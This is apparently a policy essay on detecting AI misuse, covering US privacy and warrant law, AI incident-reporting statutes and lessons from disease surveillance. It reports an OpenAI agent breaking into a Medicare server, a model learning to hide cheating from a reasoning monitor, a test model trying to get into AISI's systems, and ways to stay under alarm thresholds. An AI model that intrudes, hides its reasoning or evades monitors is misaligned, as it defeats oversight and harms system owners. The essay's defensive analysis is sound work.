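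That is one reason to keep health data away from the police. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital had tested pregnant women for cocaine and passed positive results to the police, who arrested some of them. The Supreme Court held that the hospital needed a warrant or the women's consent to do this, because the immediate purpose of the tests was to gather evidence of crime. A 2020 New York law bars the police from the state's COVID-19 tracing records. Singapore promised to use data from its tracing app only for tracing, but admitted in January 2021 that the police could obtain it and had already done so in a murder case.

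Investigators of AI misuse will find it much harder than health officials do to separate protecting the public from prosecuting offenders. A health department identifies a measles patient mainly to offer care and protect contacts, while someone who directs AI agents to attack a water company may well end up in court. The looser rules for health officials are therefore a poor guide to what the police could demand from an AI provider.

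### What a provider may look at, and what it may hand over

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It does not bind private companies acting for themselves, so a provider can inspect its own logs as far as its contracts and privacy law allow. Separate rules govern giving the results to the police.

Most of those rules are in the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote with early email in mind. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that the Act also covers AI prompts and replies. For over 20 years, courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though no human is at the other end, and search terms as the contents of those communications. Federal agents also cited the Act in an application for a warrant directed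 to OpenAI, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent who wrote it may have copied the citation from a template.

If that argument is right, the rules are roughly as follows.

| | Prompts and replies | Basic account details, such as name and login times | Group counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider examines them itself | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Provider volunteers them to the police | Forbidden, with some exceptions | Forbidden, with some exceptions | Generally allowed |
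| Provider volunteers them in an emergency | Allowed | Allowed | Generally allowed |
| Government compels them | Warrant, in practice | Subpoena | Usually a subpoena |

An emergency exists when the provider believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury and that the disclosure can't wait. An agent tampering with a hospital's power supply would probably qualify, but one quietly copying a competitor's designs would not. In an emergency, the provider may give the police the relevant conversations, but it does not have to. The Act therefore leaves the decision to the company's own criteria, as OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge account illustrates.

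Outside an emergency, a provider may disclose conversations if the user consents or if it needs to protect its own rights or property. It may also give the police evidence of a crime if it found the evidence inadvertently, but a provider that runs software to look for crimes may struggle to argue that its findings were inadvertent.

The Act restricts providers from giving account details to the government but not to anybody else, so a provider could tell a water company which customer's agents were attacking it, and the water company could tell the police. Other privacy laws, or the provider's promises to its customers, might still prevent this.

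The government can order a provider to preserve logs for 90 days, and renew the order for another 90, without going to a judge. The provider keeps a copy so that the logs don't disappear while investigators seek the legal authority they need to read them.

If the Act does not cover AI systems, users may be worse off. The police might still need a warrant under the Constitution, but the Act's ban on voluntarily disclosing conversations would not apply.

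A law that required providers to monitor their users would raise a harder problem, because courts can treat a private company as an agent of the government. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required railways to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and allowed them to run other tests. The Court held that even the optional tests were government searches, since the government had encouraged them, removed the legal obstacles and wanted the results. It still allowed the tests without a warrant, because their purpose was to prevent accidents.

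Together, *Skinner* and *Ferguson* suggest that the government could more easily require AI monitoring for safety than for catching criminals. A provider that found and repaired a fault in its agents would be similar to the railway in *Skinner*, while one that had to report every suspicious account to the police would be similar to the Charleston hospital in *Ferguson*.

Congress already requires companies to report users in one situation. A company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the national tipline, normally with what it knows about the account. The same law says that companies do not have to search for the material, which helps them argue that they search by choice and not as agents of the government.

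### A warrant in three stages

The Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. The case began in May 2019, when a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. There was no suspect, but cameras had shown the robber using a mobile phone beforehand, so the police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to search its records for phones that were in a given area at a given time. The warrant directed Google to respond in three stages, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*.

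| Stage | Phones | What Google gave the police |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | Locations within 150 metres of the credit union, from 30 minutes before the robbery to 30 minutes after, without names |
| 2 | 9 | Locations anywhere, from an hour before to an hour after, without names |
| 3 | 3 | Names and phone numbers |

Between stages, the police chose which phones to pursue by comparing their movements with the robber's. One of the last three phones belonged to Okello Chatrie, who had entered the area ten minutes before the robbery. He pleaded guilty but appealed over the use of the location data.

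The data came from Location History, an optional feature that could place a phone to within about 20 metres every two minutes. A federal appeals court panel had ruled that Chatrie gave up his privacy in the data by sharing it with Google. The panel relied on the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s that lets the government obtain records such as cheques and dialled phone numbers without a warrant because the customer has already revealed them to a bank or phone company.

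The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices that people reasonably expect their phone's location records to be private, and that the police conduct a search when they get those records from a company. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to matter. The majority replied that even a short record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and that "[w]here the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies". It also found that Chatrie had not given up his privacy by switching the feature on, because using a phone's ordinary services does not meaningfully share private information.

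Justice Gorsuch provided the sixth vote, but on the ground that the records were Chatrie's own property. Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented. They thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his movements, and Alito added that the decision would probably not help Chatrie. The lower courts can still admit the evidence if the police relied on the warrant in good faith.

UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out that the holding does not settle whether a geofence warrant can be valid. The Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, to decide whether the warrant met two constitutional requirements at each step: probable cause (a fair likelihood that the search will turn up evidence of a crime) and particularity (a sufficiently exact description of what the police may search). In October,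 Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) reported that the Fourth Circuit had scheduled a hearing.

Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have answered part of the question immediately. She wrote that at least the second and third stages were unconstitutional. No judge supervised the narrowing, so the police and Google decided between them whose data to examine next.

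### Does anonymity make the first stage safe?

A two-stage system for AI depends on the idea that the first stage intrudes very little because it names nobody. *Chatrie* gives that idea limited support. Google sent no names until the end, but the Court treated the whole process as a search and told the lower court to examine every step. Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, had also argued that anonymity in the early stages should not determine whether a search had taken place, even though he supported the government's case.

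However, in the first stage in *Chatrie*, the police received the separate movements of 19 phones, not aggregate data in the public health sense. A track that ends at someone's house can reveal who lives there. The Court did not consider a case in which Google said only that 19 phones were nearby. An AI provider that tells the government how many accounts tried to log in to water companies is therefore in a much stronger legal position than one that sends 19 transcripts with the names removed.

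Jackson's objection is also easy to answer in an AI system. A warrant could state in advance how investigators will narrow the group, for example by keeping only accounts that attacked both water companies. If investigators want a different test, they can go back to the judge. This would take perhaps a few hours at each stage, and a provider can block the attacks in the meantime.

Probable cause is a harder question. If the robber's phone was certainly among the 19, each phone had about a 5% chance of being his, rising to 11% when nine phones were left and 33% when three were. Courts refuse to define probable cause as a percentage, but in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) the Supreme Court allowed the police to arrest any of three men in a car that contained cocaine. The comparison is loose because the Court inferred that the men were acting together, and three strangers near a credit union probably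 were not.

In the earlier example, a confirmed alarm had a 60% chance of being real and left 12 accounts. If there is one culprit, each account has a 5% chance of belonging to that person, about the same as each phone in the first stage of *Chatrie*. An alarm that is excellent by public health standards may therefore be weak evidence against any one account. A judge could still allow a limited search of all 12, but the provider should not assume that one will.

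### Searching AI records without a suspect

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of demand for AI conversations. In a targeted demand, the police already have a suspect and want that person's conversations. In a reverse demand, they have a topic or phrase and want to know who typed it. An alarm from group data would lead to a reverse demand.

Targeted demands are now fairly routine. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan refused to block a warrant for the ChatGPT records of a man accused of securities fraud. They argue that *Chatrie* does not protect chat records by itself, because it concerns location. *United States v. Warshak* (2010) is a stronger authority, because there a federal appeals court required a warrant for the contents of emails stored by a provider. *Chatrie* also helps answer the claim that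 users give up their privacy by typing into a company's system, because Kagan compared location records to emails, documents and photographs that people regard as their own even when Google stores them. A conversation with a chatbot fits that description at least as well.

The law on reverse demands is unsettled. The closest precedents concern keyword warrants, which the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* defines as demands for the accounts of people who entered a given search term. Colorado's highest court ruled in 2023 that the state constitution protects search histories. Pennsylvania's highest court upheld a keyword warrant in a rape investigation, in what Fortune (2026) describes as a recent decision. NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States*, an advisory from the defence lawyers' association that litigated the case, argues that the Pennsylvania ruling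 should now be re-examined and that AI prompts deserve the same protection as searches. This is an advocate's view, but a prompt usually reveals more than a search, so it would be strange to protect prompts less.

The broadest objection would rule out reverse searches altogether. Chatrie argued that to find the 19 phones, Google had to search the records of all 500 million people who used the feature, which he compared to opening every safe deposit box in a bank because one might hold contraband. Another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, accepted a similar argument in 2024 and held that geofence warrants are always unconstitutional. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* notes that the Supreme Court left that ruling standing without indicating whether it agreed. If the Fifth Circuit is right, a search of a provider's whole user base is unlawful from the first step, and conducting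 it in stages would not make it lawful.

Whether a court would allow a warrant probably depends on how closely its description fits the crime. Suppose the police ask for every account whose agent sent a particular malicious command to a particular water company on 3 June. Hardly anyone sends that command innocently, whereas a demand for everyone who asked about water-treatment chemicals that week would include students, engineers and people with swimming pools. Analysts can make the narrower request possible by recording exact commands and times, but those details also make the records easier to trace to a person.

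The first known federal warrant to OpenAI shows that a targeted demand can be hard to tell from a reverse one. It covered one account, in an investigation of a dark web site. Suarez and Mieczkowski count it as targeted. Pfefferkorn treats it as a reverse warrant because the police did not know who the user was and described the account by its prompts. She adds that if OpenAI can find one account this way, it can presumably find many. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant for conversations and a demand that unambiguously identifies the accounts. If it keeps to that policy, it would have to refuse a demand for a list of everyone who typed a phrase.

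Providers have considerable influence over what the government can obtain. At their peak, geofence warrants made up more than a quarter of all US warrants to Google, according to Pfefferkorn. Google then moved location histories onto users' phones, and says it can no longer carry out such warrants. An AI provider's decision about who holds the linkage key has a similar effect. The government can still use a warrant to obtain a key held by a third party, unless the key has been destroyed.

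ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that *Chatrie* restricts the police and places no new limits on what providers do for themselves, although it may change what customers expect. A company may therefore run a search across all its users that the police could not order it to run. This tempts officials to ask informally, and a company that agrees may become the government's agent.

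### Laws that require reports of incidents

Several new laws require AI companies to tell the government when something goes wrong. Like reportable-disease laws, they have a list of what must be reported, a deadline and an agency that receives the reports. Disease reports name the patient, but none of the three main AI laws requires a company to name a user.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | What the company reports |
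|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Much the same as in California |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general models | In force since August 2025 | "Without undue delay" | The serious incident and possible corrective measures |

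California's law covers four kinds of event: theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Only the last can qualify before anyone is hurt. Members of the public can also send reports to the state's emergency office, much as an alert doctor can report a case that a system based only on counts would miss. New York's definitions closely follow California's, so its main addition is faster reporting.

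The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. Reports under the code should include the chain of events, the model involved and the victim or affected group, but they need not identify the customer whose account was responsible. The Act has separate reporting rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone them.

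If a customer used an AI agent to help plan a biological attack, a company could meet its duty in all three places by describing the event and the model's role. The authorities would then need a warrant or an emergency disclosure to learn who the customer was. This separation is sensible because it lets a regulator look for patterns in the reports without building a list of suspects. But the laws take effect late, and an agency that receives most of its reports after someone has died will learn little about the small events that might have given a warning.

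Canada is considering a law that deals more directly with when to report a person. Bill C-34, introduced in 2026, would require AI chatbots to disclose their thresholds for reporting a crisis, such as a user who intends to harm somebody, according to ILR Today's *Government of Canada introduces legislation*. A new Digital Safety Commission could also issue guidance on when companies should contact the police, as GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* explains, and companies that break the law could face penalties of up to 5% of their worldwide revenue. Publishing a threshold is a much lighter duty than meeting one set by the state, because a company could comply by announcing that it reports hardly anybody.

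In September 2026, The Canadian Press reported that British Columbia had asked the federal government to change the criminal law to ensure accountability for AI (*B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney then said that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but Karadeglija could not tell whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law (*Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

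### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Someone at OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then found a way to run its own commands on the Medicare server. OpenAI says its review found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

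Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released in November.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
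| 11 September | Staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach | 92 |

The agent was OpenAI's own, so the company could identify it without a warrant, a linkage key or a customer's permission, and identification caused none of this delay. OpenAI still took 54 days to notice the breach, and found it only by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs after another incident. The failed attempt on the first agency was a small event that a count of blocked logins might have caught, but the agent moved on to Medicare so soon that an alarm might have come too late to stop it.

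The delay over the next 29 days was OpenAI's choice. The company said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response.

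The government was slow too. OpenAI had written to an address for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day, and Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September. The agency has also been slow to report its own data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit which found that the agency had sent 117 of 165 notices to the privacy regulator at least 50 days after learning of the breach.

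Stricter deadlines would have helped with only part of this. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour limit would have required a report by 15 August and a 15-day limit by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days. Based on the published facts, the breach probably falls outside all three laws, since nobody died or was injured, no infrastructure stopped working, and the agent was not trying to deceive OpenAI. Even if one of the laws had applied, the report would have gone to officials in California, New York or Brussels, who do not run any of the affected computers.

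Australia plans to introduce its own AI safety legislation in 2027. A useful rule would require a company that learns one of its agents has probably broken into someone else's system to tell the owner within days, even if the company does not yet know how the agent got in. Measles reporting works this way in most US states, where doctors must report a suspected case immediately, usually by telephone, and the laboratory confirms it afterwards.

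## When the target is trying to avoid detection

In 2006, Swedish researchers found a strain of chlamydia that had lost the piece of DNA that two widely used tests detected. Laboratories told infected patients that they were healthy, and the patients passed the strain on. The strain became much more common in counties that used those tests than in counties that used a different one, and the manufacturers had to redesign the tests.

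The bacteria adapted to the monitoring only through selection. A mutation had to arise by chance, and the strain then had to spread from person to person before it made much difference. People and some AI systems can read or guess an alarm rule and change their plans before their first attempt. An adversarial actor is a person or AI system that changes its behaviour in this way to avoid detection.

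The usual measures of an alarm's performance are less useful when the target is trying to avoid detection. If an alarm catches 80% of test events, that figure describes events whose size and timing the testers chose. An adversary would choose the size and timing to avoid setting off the alarm, so the true detection rate could be far lower. Planted tests will reveal this only if the people who plant them also try to evade the alarm.

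### Four ways to avoid an alarm

The simplest way to avoid detection is to do less at a time. Group monitoring relies on harmful activity eventually standing out from ordinary variation, and an operator can prevent that by keeping the excess small. Even a cumulative sum won't detect a daily rise that stays below its allowance. But the threshold still limits how fast the operator can work. If a provider would notice 20 extra attempts to guess passwords in a day, a thief who needs 10,000 attempts must spread them over at least 500 days, which may make the theft pointless. This limit doesn't help against a single concealed act. To catch that, the provider has to check individual requests.

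An operator can also divide the work, which undermines the assumption that analysts will count related events together. That assumption can fail even when nobody is hiding anything. *Syndromic Surveillance and Bioterrorism-related Epidemics* (Buehler, Berkelman and colleagues, 2003) mentions 28 people who developed botulism in 1985 after eating at the same restaurant. They fell ill in different places, and doctors gave all of them other diagnoses before anyone recognised the outbreak.

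Activity spread too thinly to set off an alarm in any one group can still be detected by adding the groups' counts together. Suppose an operator spreads 100 extra login attempts in a day evenly over 25 clusters of accounts, each of which normally makes 16 attempts a day. Each cluster's count rises by four, which is one standard deviation if the attempts are independent and too little to set off an alarm. Together the clusters normally make 400 attempts, so an extra 100 is five standard deviations. But analysts have to know which clusters to add. They can combine clusters that share something the operator would find hard to change, such as the target or the payment card. The coordinated accounts found with Clio had a topic in common. If the operator uses several providers, the company under attack may be the only one that can see every attempt.

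The third option is to stop using the provider's service and run a downloaded model on private computers. The provider's counts cover only its own customers, so they fall when such a person leaves, just as they would if a safeguard had worked. Defence is then left to others. The victim of an attack has its own logs, and a company that sells synthetic DNA can check what a customer orders, whichever model helped to plan the experiment.

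Finally, an adversarial actor can create false alarms, which statistical methods treat as accidents unrelated to real events. In October 2001, after the first anthrax cases, the FBI's director said the bureau had responded to more than 2,300 suspected incidents involving anthrax or other dangerous substances in about two weeks. Most were false alarms or practical jokes. If a provider's analysts can investigate ten alarms a day and somebody generates 90 false ones, a real alarm has about a 10% chance of getting attention that day. Analysts can give priority to alarms supported by a second source, which are harder to fake, and treat a sudden flood of alarms as an incident in itself. Somebody might also stage an alarm to get a rival's accounts examined.

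### The anthrax letters

The anthrax attacks of 2001 are the best-documented test of public health monitoring against a deliberate attacker. Someone mailed envelopes of anthrax spores to American news companies and two senators. Investigators recovered four of the envelopes, two postmarked 18 September and two postmarked 9 October. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) describes 22 cases among residents of seven states. Eleven people had inhaled the spores, and five of them died.

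The sender of the 2001 anthrax letters hid their identity but did little to hide the attack. The September letters told the reader to take penicillin, and the October ones named anthrax. Even so, nine people fell ill before any laboratory had identified the disease. The first person diagnosed was a 63-year-old photo editor in Florida, who went into hospital on 2 October with a fever and confusion. The state laboratory confirmed anthrax in his spinal fluid two days later.

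*First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax in the United States* (Traeger, Wiersma and colleagues, 2002) describes how investigators then found the source by retracing the man's previous 60 days and testing the places he had been. His computer keyboard and his mailbox at work were contaminated, but his home and the places where he shopped and fished were not. Colleagues remembered him holding a letter with white powder on it over the keyboard on 19 September. Investigators never found the letter, but they tested local post offices in reverse order along the route the mail had probably taken and found spores in six out of seven.

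Health departments monitored emergency rooms once the investigation began, but according to Jernigan and colleagues, most cases were found through laboratories, doctors and the patients themselves. News coverage probably helped, because doctors began to recognise skin infections they had missed in September.

Group counts would almost certainly not have found the anthrax attack first. *Surveillance for Anthrax Cases Associated with Contaminated Letters* (Tan, Sandhu and colleagues, 2002) reports that hospitals in and around New Jersey recorded 240,160 emergency visits in the eight weeks after officials set up special monitoring, or about 4,400 a day. A count of that size varies by chance by at least 66 from day to day, whereas New Jersey had only six anthrax cases, which had begun over about three weeks.

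A narrower count would have helped only a little. After the health department tightened its definition of possible inhalational anthrax, hospitals reported about three such patients a day. If both of New Jersey's inhalational cases had arrived on the same day, the count would have risen from three to five, an increase of 1.2 standard deviations. Officials wrote that definition only because they already knew what they were looking for. The smallest release that Buckeridge and colleagues simulated infected an average of 15,000 people, so a system could do well in their test and still miss the real attack.

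Surveillance could also have gained little time. Buehler and colleagues found that only two of the 11 people with inhalational anthrax had visited an emergency room and gone home before they were admitted to hospital. For eight of the 11, a routine culture pointed to anthrax within about a day.

The attack also changed between the two mailings. Two of the 11 cases linked to the September letters were inhalational, compared with seven of the eight linked to the October letters, which may have contained a finer powder. Officials had not expected sealed envelopes to endanger the people who sorted them, and two postal workers in the Washington area died. Early cases in a natural outbreak usually help investigators predict later ones, but Jernigan and colleagues warn that an attacker who varies the method can make early cases misleading.

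Two of the deaths remain hard to explain. In New York, health officials and the police examined a hospital worker's belongings and her journeys on public transport, but nobody established how she was exposed (Holtz, Ackelsberg and colleagues, *Isolated Case of Bioterrorism-related Inhalational Anthrax, New York City, 2001*, 2003). In Connecticut, a 94-year-old woman died, but investigators found no spores in her home. Williams, Parashar and colleagues searched hospital records, death certificates and veterinary reports, and found no other case in the state (*Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax Surveillance, Connecticut, September–December, 2001*, 2002).

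The best clue in the Connecticut case came from the post office's sorting records. A machine had processed an envelope 15 seconds after one of the senators' letters, and that envelope had gone to an address four miles from the woman's home. Investigators recovered it and found spores. The post office hadn't kept the records to detect anthrax, but they were detailed enough for investigators to connect two events that no group count would have linked.

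Finding the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters took much longer than finding the source of the infections. In 2010, the US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist, had acted alone. He had died in 2008, before any trial, and a 2011 review by the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the question. Ivins had helped the FBI examine powder from one of the letters. If the department was right, the attacker was close enough to the investigation to learn a good deal about it. An AI provider should consider that the person it is looking for could be on its own staff.

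### BioWatch

The letters prompted the US government to build BioWatch, a warning system for larger attacks. It began in 2003, within 80 days of the president's announcement. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) describes about 600 collectors that draw air through filters in more than 30 cities. Workers take the filters to laboratories, which test them for the DNA of five dangerous agents. If a filter tests positive, the laboratories run further tests, and an alarm comes 12 to 36 hours after the agent reaches the collector.

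BioWatch raised 149 alarms from 2003 to 2014, and none was linked to an attack or a threat to health. Most came from a harmless relative of the bacterium that causes tularaemia, a disease that can be fatal. Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to measure how common such relatives were in city air, so the system started without a baseline. In December 2012 the laboratories adopted tests that could distinguish these relatives from the harmful bacterium, and BioWatch raised no more alarms through 2014. GAO did not establish whether the new tests were the reason.

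The Department of Homeland Security, which runs BioWatch, disputes the term "false alarm". In CIDRAP's *Public health officials respond to critique of BioWatch*, Alexander Garza, then the department's chief medical officer, said the system had found naturally occurring pathogens 37 times in 7 million tests. He compared it to a smoke detector, which responds to burnt toast as well as fire. The Los Angeles Times' *The biodefender that cries wolf* (2012) reported that federal agencies had documented 56 false alarms by the end of 2008. GAO's total may be higher partly because it counts each collector separately.

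Garza's comparison of these alarms to burnt toast setting off a smoke detector is too generous, because burnt toast does produce smoke, while most of these alarms came from a different organism than the one the tests were meant to detect. His figures show that the tests went wrong only about once in 190,000. But attacks are so much rarer that none of the 149 alarms was a real one, which makes the positive predictive value zero. Statistically, the true value could be as high as about 2%, but even then an alarm would be a weak reason to evacuate a city.

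Local officials seem to have drawn the same conclusion. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) describes alarms that threatened to disrupt the 2008 Democratic convention and the 2004 Super Bowl. Officials disregarded them, sometimes after hours of tense discussion. As of 2012, no city had ordered an evacuation or handed out emergency medicines because of BioWatch. Each decision was probably right, but together they meant that a real attacker would have benefited from many false alarms without having to cause any.

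An attacker could also release too little for BioWatch to detect, or release it where the collectors wouldn't pick it up. The department says the system can detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but GAO found no reliable evidence for this. The collectors are mostly outdoors, so they would probably have missed the 2001 letters, which released spores inside offices and sorting centres. According to HSToday, a biodefence commission thinks that patients arriving at hospitals would probably reveal an attack before BioWatch did.

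Attempts to improve BioWatch have gone badly. GAO advised the department to establish what BioWatch could detect before upgrading it, but later closed that recommendation as not implemented. GAO's *Biodefense* explains that one proposed upgrade used sensors that could not distinguish pollen or dust from dangerous agents. BioWatch still continues, and in July 2026 FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* offered $35 million to help run it.

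The best remaining argument for BioWatch is deterrence. If the collectors deterred someone from releasing anthrax in a city centre, the alarm records would not show it. GAO reasonably left deterrence out of its assessment because it had no meaningful way to evaluate it. An AI provider that claims to deter misuse will have the same difficulty proving it.

### Drug policing through sewage

Police also use sewage to look for people who are trying to avoid detection. Scientific American's *China Expands Surveillance of Sewage to Police Illegal Drug Use*, a reprint of a 2018 article from *Nature*, reports that dozens of Chinese cities were testing sewage for drugs and the substances the body turns them into. Zhongshan, a southern city, used the results to judge whether its drug-reduction programmes were working. Its police also used them to help find a drug manufacturer, whom they arrested.

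Chemists can sometimes tell whether a drug in sewage came from people taking it or from a laboratory making it. MDMA, or ecstasy, has two mirror-image forms. Illegal laboratories normally produce them in equal amounts, but the body breaks one down faster, so urine contains an uneven mixture. In a 2014 study of Dutch sewage, Emke and colleagues found an unusually large amount of MDMA in Utrecht, with the two forms nearly equal. They concluded that someone had poured the drug down the drain and linked the dumping to a police raid on a nearby production site, so the sewage analysis did not lead the police to the site.

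A drug manufacturer who knows that sewage is being tested can dispose of waste somewhere else, but ordinary users can't easily avoid the sewers. The monitoring may therefore work best against the people who do the least harm. According to VICE's *China is Using Mass Pee and Poo Surveillance*, a handful of Chinese cities planned to use sewage data to set targets for arresting drug users. Such a target can hurt people even though the data name nobody, because the police know how many users to arrest but not who they are. An AI provider could make a similar mistake by expecting its investigators to close a certain number of accounts whenever an anonymous count of misuse rose.

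### A disease centre for the internet

Computer security researchers borrowed the public health model more than twenty years ago. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anybody's help. In July 2001, a worm called Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. The following year, Stuart Staniford, Vern Paxson and Nicholas Weaver argued in *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time* that a better-designed worm could spread in minutes. They proposed a "Cyber-Center for Disease Control" to detect outbreaks, analyse new worms and help stop them.

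One way to detect a worm is to put sensors on unused internet addresses. Nobody has a good reason to contact these addresses, so the baseline is low and most traffic to them is either a mistake or suspicious. A worm that picks its targets at random will soon reach one. If the sensors cover one address in 256 and an infected computer tries ten addresses a second, it will contact a sensor after about 26 seconds on average.

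Sensor records worked well for measuring worms. In 2005, Abhishek Kumar, Paxson and Weaver used them to reconstruct the spread of a worm called Witty. They also identified the address from which its author had launched it, because the computer there had not chosen its targets in the same way as the machines it infected.

Stopping a worm was harder than detecting one. In January 2003, the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Sensors recorded the outbreak, but it spread too fast for any committee to meet and respond. Network operators limited the damage afterwards by blocking the worm's traffic. Automatic updates and firewalls switched on by default were probably the most useful measures in the longer run, and they protected users without identifying anyone. Worms did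 not disappear, and some criminals may have moved to quieter and more profitable methods.

The sensors were much less useful against those quieter methods, because an intruder who has chosen a particular company has no reason to contact random addresses. In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a software company. Up to 18,000 organisations received it, but the intruders pursued only about 100 companies and nine US government agencies. They went unnoticed for months. As in Florida in 2001, the discovery came from looking closely at one odd case, when the security company FireEye investigated an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account.

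Unused addresses suggest a defence for AI agents. A provider could plant decoys that no honest agent would need, such as a password for a system that does not exist. The baseline rate of use would be close to zero, so even a single use would be a meaningful signal. The choice of decoy matters because the agents that Jiang and Colditz studied sometimes opened files they did not need. Trying to use a stolen password is harder to explain innocently than opening a decoy file, which may only show curiosity.

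### AI systems that conceal their conduct

If a criminal tells an agent to hide what it is doing, the adversary is still a person, and the provider can look for that person. An AI system that hides its conduct without being told to poses a different problem.

Training can select for concealment, much as testing did with chlamydia. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and used a second model to check its written reasoning for signs of cheating. When they also penalised the flagged reasoning, the first model learned to keep cheating without writing down its intention. A provider that retrains its model whenever an alarm goes off could therefore end up with one that sets off fewer alarms but behaves no better. To reduce this risk, the provider should keep some of its monitoring signals out of training.

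A capable model may also respond to monitoring as a person would, if its instructions or training data describe the monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models are becoming harder to oversee.

Counts of concealed behaviour are likely to be too low. When AISI used an automatic monitor to count its test models' attempts to cheat, it checked the monitor against examples that people had found by hand and described the results as lower bounds. This check may not fully correct the undercount, because people also tend to find poorly hidden attempts.

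In one of AISI's tests, a setup mistake made the task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing system. This set off a security alert but caused no damage. The attempt came from outside AISI's systems, but AISI noticed because it was also guarding the testing system.

Concealment by a widely used model could also corrupt the baseline. A fraudster can be compared with millions of honest customers, but if every copy of a model hides the same kind of mistake, there are no honest copies for comparison, and the count looks normal from the first day. The provider would have to compare the model with an older one, or with records that the model cannot alter, such as network logs. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* discusses auditing models before release and investigating incidents afterwards, as well as monitoring models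 in use. An audit or investigation might reveal what a count had missed.

In other respects, an AI system is easier to investigate than a person. A provider can run the same model through a task a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, which nobody can do with a suspect. The provider can also withdraw the model if it finds a problem.

### Careless adversaries and secret thresholds

Group monitoring can still help against adversaries who know about it, because many are careless and even careful ones may repeat themselves. Whoever sent the anthrax letters used the same type of prestamped envelope and mailed all four recovered letters in or around Trenton, New Jersey. Laboratories found the bacteria indistinguishable across every patient and envelope they compared. Coordinating many accounts creates similar links, because writing new code and finding a new payment card for each account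 would remove most of the benefit of automation.

A provider can also make its threshold harder to guess. Suppose it normally raises an alarm when a count is three standard deviations above the baseline, which would happen by chance about once in 740 days if the counts followed a normal distribution. On one day in ten, chosen at random and kept secret, it lowers the threshold to two. False alarms then occur about once in 290 days, or 2.6 times as often. An operator who holds the count at 2.5 standard deviations would never trigger the fixed alarm, but would have a 96% chance of triggering the varying one within 30 days. In practice, no operator could hold the count that steady, because other customers also affect it, and this uncertainty is another reason for the operator to be cautious.

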